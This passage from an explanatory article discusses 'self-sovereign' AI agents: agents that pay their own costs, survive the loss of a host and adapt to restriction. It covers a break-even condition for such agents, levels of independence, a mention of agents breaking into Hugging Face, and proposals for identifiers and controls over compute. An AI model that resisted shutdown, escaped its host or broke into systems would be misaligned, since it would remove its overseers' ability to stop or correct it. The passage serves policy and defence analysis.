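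The Chaos study tested identity checks on a small scale. The agent recognized an impostor by a permanent user number but was fooled by a display name in a new channel. The Trail of Bits audit tested permissions more thoroughly, though in only one program, and led to repairs. IBM's graduated responses are still mainly a design.

Nobody seems to have measured how many orphans any of these methods would catch in ordinary use. Casper and Mindermann say that their principles do not yet cover retiring agents, including revoking their credentials and ending their sub-agents and background tasks, which is almost exactly the orphan problem.

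### Agents without an owner who can stop them

All these remedies are easier to apply when somebody is responsible for the agent. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider agents for which nobody is. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is one of the four authors. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can keep itself running by obtaining and spending resources, without needing continued human participation. It has four properties:

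- It works without a person overseeing it in real time.
- It obtains and spends enough money or computing to continue without a fixed human sponsor.
- It does not depend on any one machine, so no single actor can easily shut it down.
- It changes its behaviour to keep working as conditions change.

Qu and colleagues describe four levels of agent independence. At the first, a person pays the bills and can end the agent by closing the program. At the second, the agent pays for itself but still depends on one host, which can switch it off however much money the agent has. The third level is the important one for an overseer because the agent can survive the loss of a host. At the fourth, it also adapts to attempts to restrict it.

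An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue covers its costs, or

*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*op

where *R* is its revenue over a period and *C*op is the cost of running the model, tools and servers over the same period, including failed attempts. Two figures that Qu and colleagues cite suggest how close this might be. One developer reported that an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, puts the cost of running one of its models at about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. These figures come from different systems, and both are the makers' own, so they don't show that any agent has broken even. They do suggest that a small change in prices could decide the matter.

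Existing projects fall well short of the full definition. Truth Terminal is a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet. Spore.fun lets agents with wallets produce new agents and compete in a shared environment. Qu and colleagues find that most such projects depend on a single source of income, typically joke cryptocurrencies, so a rule change on one platform could ruin them. They also cite a 2025 test in which an agent completed only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects to a professional standard. Agents have improved greatly since then, so that figure is a poor guide to what one could earn today.

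### Inevitable, or open to intervention

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, considers self-sovereign agents inevitable. The abilities they need, such as working for long periods and handling money, also make agents useful to businesses. Some people might release them on purpose, and Ball says he has met well-funded people who intend to. He points out that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not self-sovereign, because they ran on computers that OpenAI could have unplugged.

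Ball opposes a complete ban because he thinks it would shut lawful agents out of ordinary work and push them towards crime. He would instead give every agent a lasting identifier, somewhat like a Social Security number. An agent that works for a person would be traceable to that person. An ownerless agent would have its own identifier, and if it committed crimes, companies could refuse to deal with it and authorities could freeze its assets. He would also restrict what ownerless agents may do in the physical world, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers.

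Ball admits that such a system is nowhere near ready and doubts that the US government could build it. It also carries risks for people, since tracing agents to their owners requires identifiers for humans too. He wants to keep anonymous speech possible but end anonymity for customers who rent large amounts of computing power.

The opposing view is that cloud companies, model providers and governments can prevent such agents from lasting. The agents all need computing power, and the strongest hosted models come from a few companies that can refuse service. Ball himself calls running costs the only built-in limit on how far agents can multiply. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the skill. An agent that lost access to hosted models would have to use a less capable open model, and the largest open models still need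 specialised computers that somebody owns.

Qu and colleagues reply that central control affects how common self-sovereign agents are, not whether they exist. That is probably right, but their number matters a great deal, because police could deal with a hundred such agents, while ten million could crowd people out of online work. Qu and colleagues themselves recommend watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power and making fully automated participation in markets more costly.

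The two views overlap because Ball's plan relies on the same points of intervention. An identifier restrains an agent only if the companies that sell computing power and those that process payments refuse agents without one. The plan also needs many companies to act together. After Anthropic changed its terms in April, owners could still move their agents to another provider, whereas the operation against GameOver Zeus closed off all the botnet's channels at once.
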